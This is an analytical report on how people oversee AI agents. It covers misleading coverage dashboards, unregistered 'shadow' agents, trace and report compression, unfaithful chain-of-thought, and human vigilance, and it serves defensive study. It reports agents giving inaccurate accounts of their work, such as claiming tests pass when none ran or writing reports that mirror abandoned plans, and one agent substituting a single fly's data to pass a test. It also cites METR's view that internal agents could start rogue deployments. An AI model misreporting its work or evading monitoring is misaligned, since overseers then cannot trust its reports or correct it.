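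The first signs were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to staff between about 08:01 and the start of trading at 09:30. They named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them as they arrived, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem later that morning.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders to the exchanges for customer orders that had already been filled. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's system had registered that these orders were filled, but SMARS didn't receive that information. Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The Texas City screens lacked the same kind of comparison, between barrels flowing in and barrels flowing out.

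PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring its risk, showed positions after the trades had gone through. Senior staff saw a large volume building up at the opening in the 33 Account, which held trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but PMON didn't display limits, so a viewer had to know the figure already. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and it lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight ended up about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion short in 74 others, which together was more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

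Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the market was open and orders were still going out. They had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old Power Peg code on those servers then responded to the reused flag, so more customer orders set off the same runaway trading.

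Showing the limit next to the position would have revealed the breach sooner, but probably wouldn't have been enough. Senior staff noticed the unusual positions at the opening, yet the trading continued for most of an hour. They lacked a display that traced the orders to one server and an automatic stop when the firm passed a limit. The SEC based much of its case on the missing stop, and also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

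Knight had reviewed its controls the year before and concluded that they met the rule. In that review, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight's written description of its systems was also incomplete, so a reviewer could have checked every control in it without learning anything about the desks it left out. An early draft omitted the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of the firm's orders. The Lead Market Making desk was missing until July 2012, although it had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October by trading on leftover test data.

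### Coverage depends on the total

A coverage figure depends on its denominator, the total number of relevant actions. Dashboard makers can usually count the actions that a monitor covers. The total is harder to count because only recorded actions can be counted, so dashboard makers tend to use whatever figure is available.

In a hypothetical company, agents perform 10,000 actions in a week. Agents on the company's register perform 6,000 of these. Reviewers check 5,940 of those, and the other 60 never reach the log. Agents that staff set up on their own perform the remaining 4,000, which nobody reviews. The panel shows "99% of agent actions reviewed" because it counts only the registered agents' actions, although reviewers checked 59.4% of the total.

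| What the total includes | Actions in the total | Actions reviewed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged actions of registered agents | 5,940 | 5,940 | 100% |
| All actions of registered agents | 6,000 | 5,940 | 99% |
| All actions of all agents | 10,000 | 5,940 | 59.4% |

All three percentages are calculated correctly from the same week's work. The panel's 99% is misleading because its label omits the words "registered agents". A manager will mistake it for the figure in the bottom row and believe that one action in a hundred goes unchecked, when the true figure is about two in five.

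More generally, let s be the share of actions that registered agents perform, r the share of those that someone reviews, and u the share of all other actions that someone reviews. True coverage is

C = r × s + u × (1 − s)

Suppose a panel shows only that humans reviewed 99% of registered agents' actions, and those agents take 60% of all actions. If nobody reviews the unregistered agents' actions, the overall review rate is 59.4%. If other teams review all of them, it is 99.4%. The panel shows 99% in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know the registered agents' share of actions or the review rate for unregistered agents can't tell the two cases apart.

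By the same formula, reviewing the last 1% of registered actions would raise true coverage by 0.6 percentage points and the panel's figure to 100%. Finding and registering agents that perform 1,000 of the hidden actions, then reviewing those actions at the usual rate, would raise true coverage by 9.9 points but leave the panel at 99%. A manager whose target is the panel's figure therefore has a reason to choose the less useful task. If staff add so many unregistered agents that the registered share of actions falls from 60% to 40%, true coverage drops below 40% while the panel still shows 99%.

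A count of actions can mislead even when the total is right, because reading a calendar and wiring money each count as one action. A company might reasonably exclude calendar reads from both the numerator and denominator of any percentage it displays, but it would have to say so, and it couldn't exclude an action just because it had no record of it.

### What agent products document

A company can review an agent's actions only if the product makes them visible. The AI Agent Index, the February 2026 survey of 30 products, includes some evidence on whether products do this. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept those that were sufficiently autonomous, open to the public, and either widely used or made by a major developer. They selected 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows.

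Seven of the researchers then recorded 45 items of information about each product, from pricing to emergency stops, for a total of 1,350. Each researcher handled certain kinds of information across all the products, so that every product would be held to the same standard. At least one colleague checked each entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the drafts. Fewer than a quarter replied, and four sent substantive comments.

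For 12 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues reported either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit, a cap on usage in a given period. An operator can learn from a rate-limit notice that an agent has been busy, but not what it did. For many of the business platforms, the public documents didn't make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

The other 18 products don't necessarily offer much more, because usage monitoring is a loose category. Under this heading, the sample entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, records that users can see how much of the model's context window (the amount of text it can hold at once) is in use. That helps someone manage a long session, but it wouldn't show a security team what share of the agent's actions anyone had checked. Claude Code has other ways of showing its work, which the index lists separately.

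Some of the 12 may have monitoring that their public documents don't mention. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed absence, but the published count of 12 doesn't separate the two. Documents can also make monitoring look better than it is. A help page may describe a full activity log even if the log misses some actions, customers haven't switched it on or nobody reads it. The researchers opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but their index can't show what share of any product's activity is monitored. It also leaves out systems that companies build for their own use and agents for a single field such as law.

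### Agents missing from the register

In the invented company, unregistered agents performed 40% of the actions. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for real companies, though there is good evidence that the share is above zero.

Much of the evidence concerns "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an organisation hasn't approved. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews that researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, held with 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one of the organisations reported unapproved use. One participant estimated that close to 80 or 90% of people used unapproved tools. Others mentioned administrators with high-level access to systems, whose unlogged activity could matter much more than an office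 worker's. The organisation that reported none had blocked unapproved tools early and had observed no use since. The block may have worked, or staff may have moved to personal devices that the organisation can't see.

These interviews are weaker evidence about agents than about AI in general. Participants mostly described people typing into public chatbots, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no evidence of unapproved agents or of use in safety-critical work. The interviews also relied on what senior staff knew or suspected, and the 80–90% figure is one person's guess. The study does show that managers in heavily regulated industries routinely believe their official records are incomplete.

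Agents are harder to find than chatbots. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why the usual methods miss them. A software inventory lists installed products, but an employee can write an agent as a script of a few dozen lines that needs no installation. A network monitor detects an encrypted connection, often to an address that many unrelated services share, and it detects nothing if the model runs on the laptop itself. Suspicious behaviour doesn't reliably identify an agent either, because an ordinary program can open the same kinds of connection and run the same kinds of command.

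Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers that combines several clues, including which AI services a program contacts and what its settings files contain. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. The detector found every agent in most runs. It also flagged none of the programs that behaved exactly like agents but contacted services without AI, whereas two simpler behaviour-based rules flagged all of them.

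An agent that ran only now and then was a different matter. A scan caught it about one time in three. If each scan were an independent draw with that chance, the probability of missing the agent in n scans would be

P(missed) = (2/3)^n

If scans are independent, the chance of missing an agent is 67% after one scan and still 13% after five. Hourly scans would then lower it quickly, but real scans aren't independent. An agent that runs for two minutes each night could escape a scan on the hour every time. The detector also missed very short-lived agents and those inside a Linux environment on the Windows machine, and cloud agents were outside its scope. The test was small, and Canale and Soulis were judging their own tool, so the rates shouldn't be applied to a real office. Whatever the exact rate, a count of the agents running at the moment of a scan will understate the number in use.

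Vendors offer larger and more quotable numbers. Canale and Soulis cite one that examined nearly 10,000 developers' computing environments and found that about half had at least one MCP server, a small program that gives an agent access to tools or data. The same vendor reports that security teams see "roughly a third" of their organisation's real AI footprint. The first figure is a count, but software developers are among the people most likely to have such programs, and having one doesn't mean that an agent is using it. The second depends on the total amount of AI in an organisation, which nobody has measured, and firms that sell tools for finding hidden AI gain from a low figure. Using one third as the value of s in the formula above would therefore be a mistake.

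Agents may also come to start other agents. Canale and Soulis argue that the scripts and automations an agent leaves behind can also be unapproved, and can sometimes be agents themselves. In their simple model, the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially once agents produce them faster than the organisation retires them. They make clear that the model is not a measurement, but it shows how the total could grow without any employee deciding to add to it.

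The extreme case is a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission, which METR calls a rogue deployment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its researchers access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. The report assesses what could happen, and companies could withhold information or drop out without public notice. The four developers presumably understand agents better than most of their customers do, but METR didn't think it safe to assume that even people there would know about every agent running.

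A company can get a better total of agent activity by counting it in the systems that receive the agents' work. Suppose a finance portal receives 500 claims in a month from software accounts, but the agent dashboard recorded only 300. The other 200 came from something the dashboard doesn't cover. This comparison doesn't require scanning anyone's laptop, and it would work even if the agents' own logs had failed. However, many agents act with the privileges of the person who runs them. If an employee's unregistered agent logs in as that employee, the portal will record its claims as human work. The total is therefore a minimum, and the dashboard should label it as one.

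## Traces, summaries and test results from AI agents

A company that registers every agent and logs every action still needs someone to check the work. Few operators read the raw actions. Most read a trace that the agent's model and the surrounding software have already shortened several times, and each shortening can remove details that would have revealed a fault.

### From raw actions to a final answer

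Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser, produces a fairly typical trace. It lists the planned steps, describes each action in a line of text linked to a screenshot, summarises each group of actions and ends with a final answer. For the Lisbon hotel receipt in the expense example, such a trace might contain the following (the wording is invented):

| Layer | What the operator could read | What this layer drops |
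|---|---|---|
| Raw actions | Open receipt 17; read "Total 310,00 EUR"; write 310 in the amount column | The reason for each action |
| Step description | "Added Lisbon hotel, 310" | The currency |
| Grouped summary | "Entered all 40 receipts" | The individual amounts |
| Final answer | "Your expense report is ready" | How the agent produced it |

Software around the model records the raw actions as they happen, but the model usually writes the other layers, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). A mistake in the model's work can therefore carry over into those layers. If the model misread the 310 as dollars, its description of the step will probably treat the amount as dollars too.

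An operator could settle the question by reading the raw actions, but there are too many of them. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an operator would need about half an hour to read it.

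Most of an agent's log is also irrelevant to checking its answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step that web agents took in 96 tasks. The agents averaged about 12 steps per task, of which only three (25%) helped to verify the answer. The others were mostly scrolling, dead ends and failed attempts. An operator can't tell in advance which steps matter, so a person or a tool has to select them.

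### What final reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work appears in its final report, using 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions.

That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "updated all 30 tests" counts as one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions can't score above 7%. A thin report is also a weak warning sign. Reports on code that developers later changed or removed had left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the work than other reports.

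About a third of the claims described outcomes, such as "all tests pass". An operator can look up a claimed action in the log, but to confirm an outcome they need to find the action that checked it, and there may not be one. In one session that ended with "All tests pass", the agent had searched the test files for text but had never run a test.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model judge whether the logs supported the claims, but it was unreliable, as in Advani's tests. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged that 67% were supported and a person judged that 36% were, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The sample deliberately mixed claims that the model had accepted with claims it had rejected, so the 36% isn't an estimate of how often logs support agents' claims in general.

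Final reports can also drift back towards a plan that the agent has abandoned. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the report R, the plan P and the log L to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

where C(R, X) is the length of the longest sequence that R and X share in the same order, divided by the length of R. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work. The value rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

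Some of that correlation is built into the formula. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, whatever the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so Rep can't be positive. But where agents departed furthest from their plans, the reports typically matched the plan better than they matched the log. An operator who approved a plan and later reads a report that agrees with it could wrongly conclude that the agent followed the plan. On average, the agents dropped 28% of their planned steps.

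### Three studies of people checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in Magentic-UI's work. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, each participant ran three jobs at once: putting a pizza in an online cart, listing a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the attempts that were completed, the participant and agent together got one of nine wrong on the pizza job, five of ten on the recipes and ten of twelve on the aquarium passes.

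In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. Magentic-UI shows a live view of the browser next to the text, so the correct information was on the same screen.

In the aquarium job, the agent failed to find the youth price in six runs and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

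For the next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with citations to screenshots, and a specification listing the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. The specification also took longest to review, averaging nearly nine minutes, compared with six and a half for the others.

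Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. It may well have been, since an agent can visit a sensible website, follow a logical order and still misread one number. A flowchart of the agent's actions won't show that mistake.

The last study compared the original trace with a new interface, which added a specification and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

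| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. Here, the time difference was 41 seconds and the spread was about 62 seconds, which gives roughly −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

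The accuracy gain amounts to two judgements, 37 correct out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so they were no better at finding errors. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that participants had rejected with the original trace. The time saving is uncertain because its interval includes zero. Participants also became over a point more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

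Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that their green check marks were partly to blame. They had put one beside each requirement that the agent reported in its trace as met, even if the report was false. A product that generated its checklist from the agent's account would have the same problem as a "done" badge based on the agent's final message.

### A correct answer from the wrong method

An agent can also reach an acceptable answer by a method that its operator would reject. Passi and Singh saw this during fieldwork in a biology laboratory whose staff test coding agents on routine research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with an LED light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it took one fly with plenty of labelled data and duplicated its measurements to stand in for all the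 others.

That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result was close enough to pass the test. The same method could have given a wrong result with a less typical fly. The researchers found the substitution only when they went through the agent's steps.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label is one video frame away from the movement it describes. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

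The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked this kind of analysis by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. The plot can show within seconds that the agent has used the wrong data, without anyone reading the log. But the legs can still appear to alternate when the labels are one frame off, so even a well-chosen check misses some faults.

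The laboratory could have avoided some of these problems by specifying the method in its instructions, and the team debated how much to specify. With a short prompt, the agent fills in the method itself, and a reviewer has to find the choices it made. Someone writing a longer prompt has to anticipate every important choice, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to take over. The team also worried that a long prompt would reveal part of the solution and make the agent look more capable than it was.

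### Whether displayed reasoning explains the answer

Some dashboards also display the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before giving an answer. This text can look like the reason for what the agent did even when it isn't. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the faithful case as a path from prompt to reasoning to answer. In the unfaithful case, something in the prompt affects the answer without passing through the reasoning.

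Researchers can test for this by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Other studies it cites found that these models' reasoning was still more faithful than that of models without such training.

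Models can also keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, according to work by Boppana and colleagues cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). This text would look to an operator like careful deliberation about a question the model had not yet decided.

More encouragingly, the same review cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model can use a hint without writing out its reasoning, but in a long bookkeeping job it may depend on intermediate results it has written down. The figure of less than 20% therefore shouldn't be applied to agents' reasoning in general. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier measurements, also treats faithfulness as varying with the model and the task. It distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, since reasoning can appear faithful and still omit a key factor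 that a supervisor needs to know.

Many operators won't see the full reasoning. Only 670 of the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any displayed thinking, and its median length was 40 characters. They think the displayed text was probably a summary of the reasoning, which would shorten the trace further.

### When the tests pass

The value of a test result depends on what the test covers, even if the result seems like stronger evidence than an agent's description because a program produces it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work by typing commands. The agents tried to check their own work in 99.5% of runs. The errors that the checks reported were usually real, but the checks missed many others, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they found. The final solutions were still on average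 25 percentage points more accurate than the first attempts, so the checking may well have improved the work. But because nearly every run includes a check, a record of checking in the trace doesn't help the operator tell good work from bad.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when code passes its tests but is wrong. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent fault that passed the supplied tests, and one with a visible fault that failed them. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

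Participants repaired 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had performed. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three things that people often call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the fault. Participants were highly confident and did plenty of checking, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults.

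| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent fault |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired the other two faults without this kind of targeted check.

One task shows how a check can miss a fault. The program had to add up a member's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, and testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, wouldn't have revealed it either. A participant had to try something like a charge of 50 with a refund of 50 and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

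These stages give measured values for a chain similar to the one from fault to correction near the start of this report. Participants produced evidence of the fault in 49% of the tasks, recognised the fault in 86% of those, and repaired 87% of the faults they recognised, so they repaired the fault in about 37% of all tasks. Most of the failures came before participants had any evidence to interpret, so helping them choose a test might do more than displaying test results more clearly. The improvement between rounds fits this. Participants did extra checking in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the number of faults they recognised rose from 11 to 19.

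A dashboard that counts human reviews measures behavioural oversight, and it would have counted at least 65 of these 71 tasks as reviewed. Counting clicks or keystrokes would be no better, because when participants fixed a silent fault, they spent a larger share of the task without typing (62%, compared with 43% when they missed it), possibly because they were reading and thinking. They also spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8). Programming skill was associated with success, but experience with AI agents wasn't.

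A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible one, and 1 of 11 when there was one correct program in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Across all tasks, participants caught about 39% of silent faults before their first visible failure and 40% afterwards. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the short-lived effect as suggestive.

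The repair rates depend heavily on which faults the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the billing task but only 8% in another task. The programs were also short, so the rates may not apply to professional work on large projects. The gap between confidence and success is more likely to apply there, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar gap with a different agent and a different kind of work.

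### Designs that help people find errors

Zhang and colleagues' tool, HANSEL, picks out the web pages an agent relied on and opens them as live pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In one test task, the agent looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user could see the wrong location highlighted and correct it on the spot.

Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL on 14 people with eight tasks each, and the agent's answer was wrong in half of them. When participants reached the correct answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with an ordinary list of links. They submitted the correct answer in 82.1% of tasks with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it. Some participants only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected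 actions, without checking whether those actions were right. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the relevant pages, so users could be checking an incomplete selection.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a clearer success with a visual trace called VibeTrace, which it compared with a coding agent's standard log. The 20 participants answered questions about ten recorded sessions, and they understood the work and located errors more accurately and quickly with VibeTrace. But some questions asked them to find an error or its cause, so they knew something had gone wrong, which an operator looking at a finished job usually doesn't know.

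Samples in this field are small. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested its interface on eight people and *AgentStepper* (2026) on twelve. A study would need about 520 judgements per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 82%, even if every judgement were independent. Zhang and colleagues had 56. Their study and the one by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues both found slightly higher accuracy with the new design, so there may be a modest benefit that neither could confirm. In both studies, confidence rose more clearly than accuracy.

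Some designs do not rely solely on the operator to judge a finished trace. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues for building checks into the work as it happens, because people struggle to review a completed result. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), having the interface read the outcome back from the affected system reduced false claims of completion. For claims about tests, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any outcome if the log contains no action verifying it. "All tests pass" would carry a warning if the agent had never run the tests.

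Listing the agent's assumptions is also promising. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues praised these lists and sometimes used them to find errors. On the expense report, a line such as "assumed that all amounts are in dollars" would lead an operator to the Lisbon receipt. But the researchers wrote these lists by hand. An agent that misread euros as dollars might not identify this as an assumption, and would then leave it off its list.

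## How displays affect vigilance

Vigilance is the sustained readiness to notice rare events that need a response. It is harder to keep up when an agent produces few faults, and harder still when a dashboard overstates its own coverage, because faults then seem even rarer. In the main experiments on checking an agent's work, half or more of the results were wrong, a far higher rate than an operator with a good agent would see. Most of the evidence on vigilance comes from laboratory watch-keeping, X-ray screening and flight simulators. Research on people who supervise AI agents is newer and more limited.

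### Why people miss rare faults

People get worse at watching the longer they do it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the study of this decline to Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets over time. The decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, and it comes sooner in harder tasks. It also affects professionals. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study of checkpoint screeners whose hit rate, the share of prohibited items they found, dropped by 2% after ten minutes when workload was high and then fell at an increasing rate.

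Psychologists agree that vigilance declines but not on why. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes the cause as still a central problem after more than 75 years. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for humans, however hard they try.

Part of the dispute is over what a falling hit rate means. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a fault from sound work, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

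d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is sensitivity and a higher c means more caution. Suppose an operator starts a shift by catching 80% of faults and wrongly objecting to 10% of sound work. An hour later, the operator catches only 65%. If false alarms have dropped to 4%, d′ is still about 2.1 and the operator has simply become more reluctant to object. If false alarms are still at 10%, d′ has fallen to about 1.7, and the operator really is worse at telling good work from bad. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites researchers who attribute much of the decline to caution. If they're right, feedback and incentives might recover some of the lost hits, while a real loss of sensitivity probably calls for rest or a clearer display.

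Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss targets. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold as the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. One explanation is that people who nearly always answer "nothing there" begin to give that answer too quickly. Targets are often rarer in practice than in these experiments. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put their prevalence well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

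A more reliable agent is still worth having. If its fault rate falls from 50% to 1% while the operator's miss rate rises from 10% to 40%, missed faults per 1,000 jobs fall from 50 to 4. But a company that tested its operators on a batch where half the jobs were faulty would believe they catch 90% of faults, when they catch 60% in daily work.

Supervisors also lose practice at the work. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves an operator two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The machine handles the routine cases that used to keep the operator in practice, and the operator has to step in when something unusual happens.

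### The green light in the flight simulator

The best-known experiments on monitoring automation used a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults steer a target with a joystick, manage fuel levels by hand and supervise an automated system that watched four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a gauge's pointer off centre. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on throughout the ten seconds the participant had to spot the pointer and press a key.

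For half of the participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions, and the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

The variable-automation and constant-automation groups didn't differ significantly in detecting the automation's misses in the first block, but they did in all 11 that followed. After the fourth block, the variable group was detecting more than 80% of the misses, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the automation shut down, the constant group improved but never caught up. Both groups had detected malfunctions equally well by hand before using the automation. They also did equally well at steering and fuel management, so the variable group hadn't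 improved its detection by neglecting those tasks.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people on this kind of simulation. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting the automation's misses when its reliability was constant than when it varied. But when they had only the gauges to watch, they caught the misses very efficiently in both conditions. The effect therefore depended on competing work, which most people who use agents have plenty of, because they delegate a job so that they can do something else.

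Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people who work with unchanging automation form an early opinion of it and stop revising that opinion. A dashboard that shows the same green tick after every job similarly gives an operator little reason to revise it. The experiments didn't test the effect of such a display, though, because the green light behaved the same way in both groups.

### Complacency and optimal checking

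Parasuraman and colleagues called the constant group's behaviour complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that using the word blames the operator for missing signals when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). An operator with several things to watch can't watch them all the time, so even one who divided their attention perfectly would miss some faults. A missed fault therefore doesn't prove that the operator checked too little. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that they looked less often.

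In the simulator, a participant who wanted to catch every malfunction the automation missed had to look at the gauges at least once every ten seconds, or 60 times in a block. With the more reliable automation, they would find two in those 60 looks. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they were responsible for what it missed. Looking at the gauges less often may have been a sensible way to follow those instructions.

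*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for efficient monitoring by assigning penalties to the ways that people divided their attention. The best strategy in the model did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

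This weakens the case for complacency but doesn't rule it out. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in monitoring between people whose automation missed seven malfunctions per block and those whose automation missed two. If people had simply matched their checking to the risk, the first group should have watched more closely. But with only about six people in each group, the researchers could easily have overlooked a difference.

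### What an overstated figure does to checking

For an operator who decides whether to open and check each finished job, a short formula can serve as the standard. Let q be the chance that a job contains a fault, m the share of faults that the automation catches, d the chance that the operator's check finds a fault that remains, and L the loss if it goes through. A check is worth making when

q(1 − m)dL > cost of the check

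The first part, q(1 − m), is the chance that a job still contains a fault after the automation has dealt with it. Multiplying by d gives the chance that a fault remains and the check finds it, and multiplying by L gives the average loss the check prevents.

Suppose that one job in 100 has a fault, each fault costs $10,000, and a $5 check finds 60% of the faults that the automation misses. The dashboard implies that the automation catches 99% of faults, but it really catches 70%. A check therefore seems to be worth 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $0.60, which is less than it costs, when it is really worth 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $18, which is more than it costs.

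| Checking all of 1,000 jobs | If m is 0.99, as claimed | If m is 0.70, the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Faults left by the automation | 0.1 | 3 |
| Faults the operator would find | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| Loss prevented | $600 | $18,000 |
| Cost of checking | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Net result | −$4,400 | +$13,000 |

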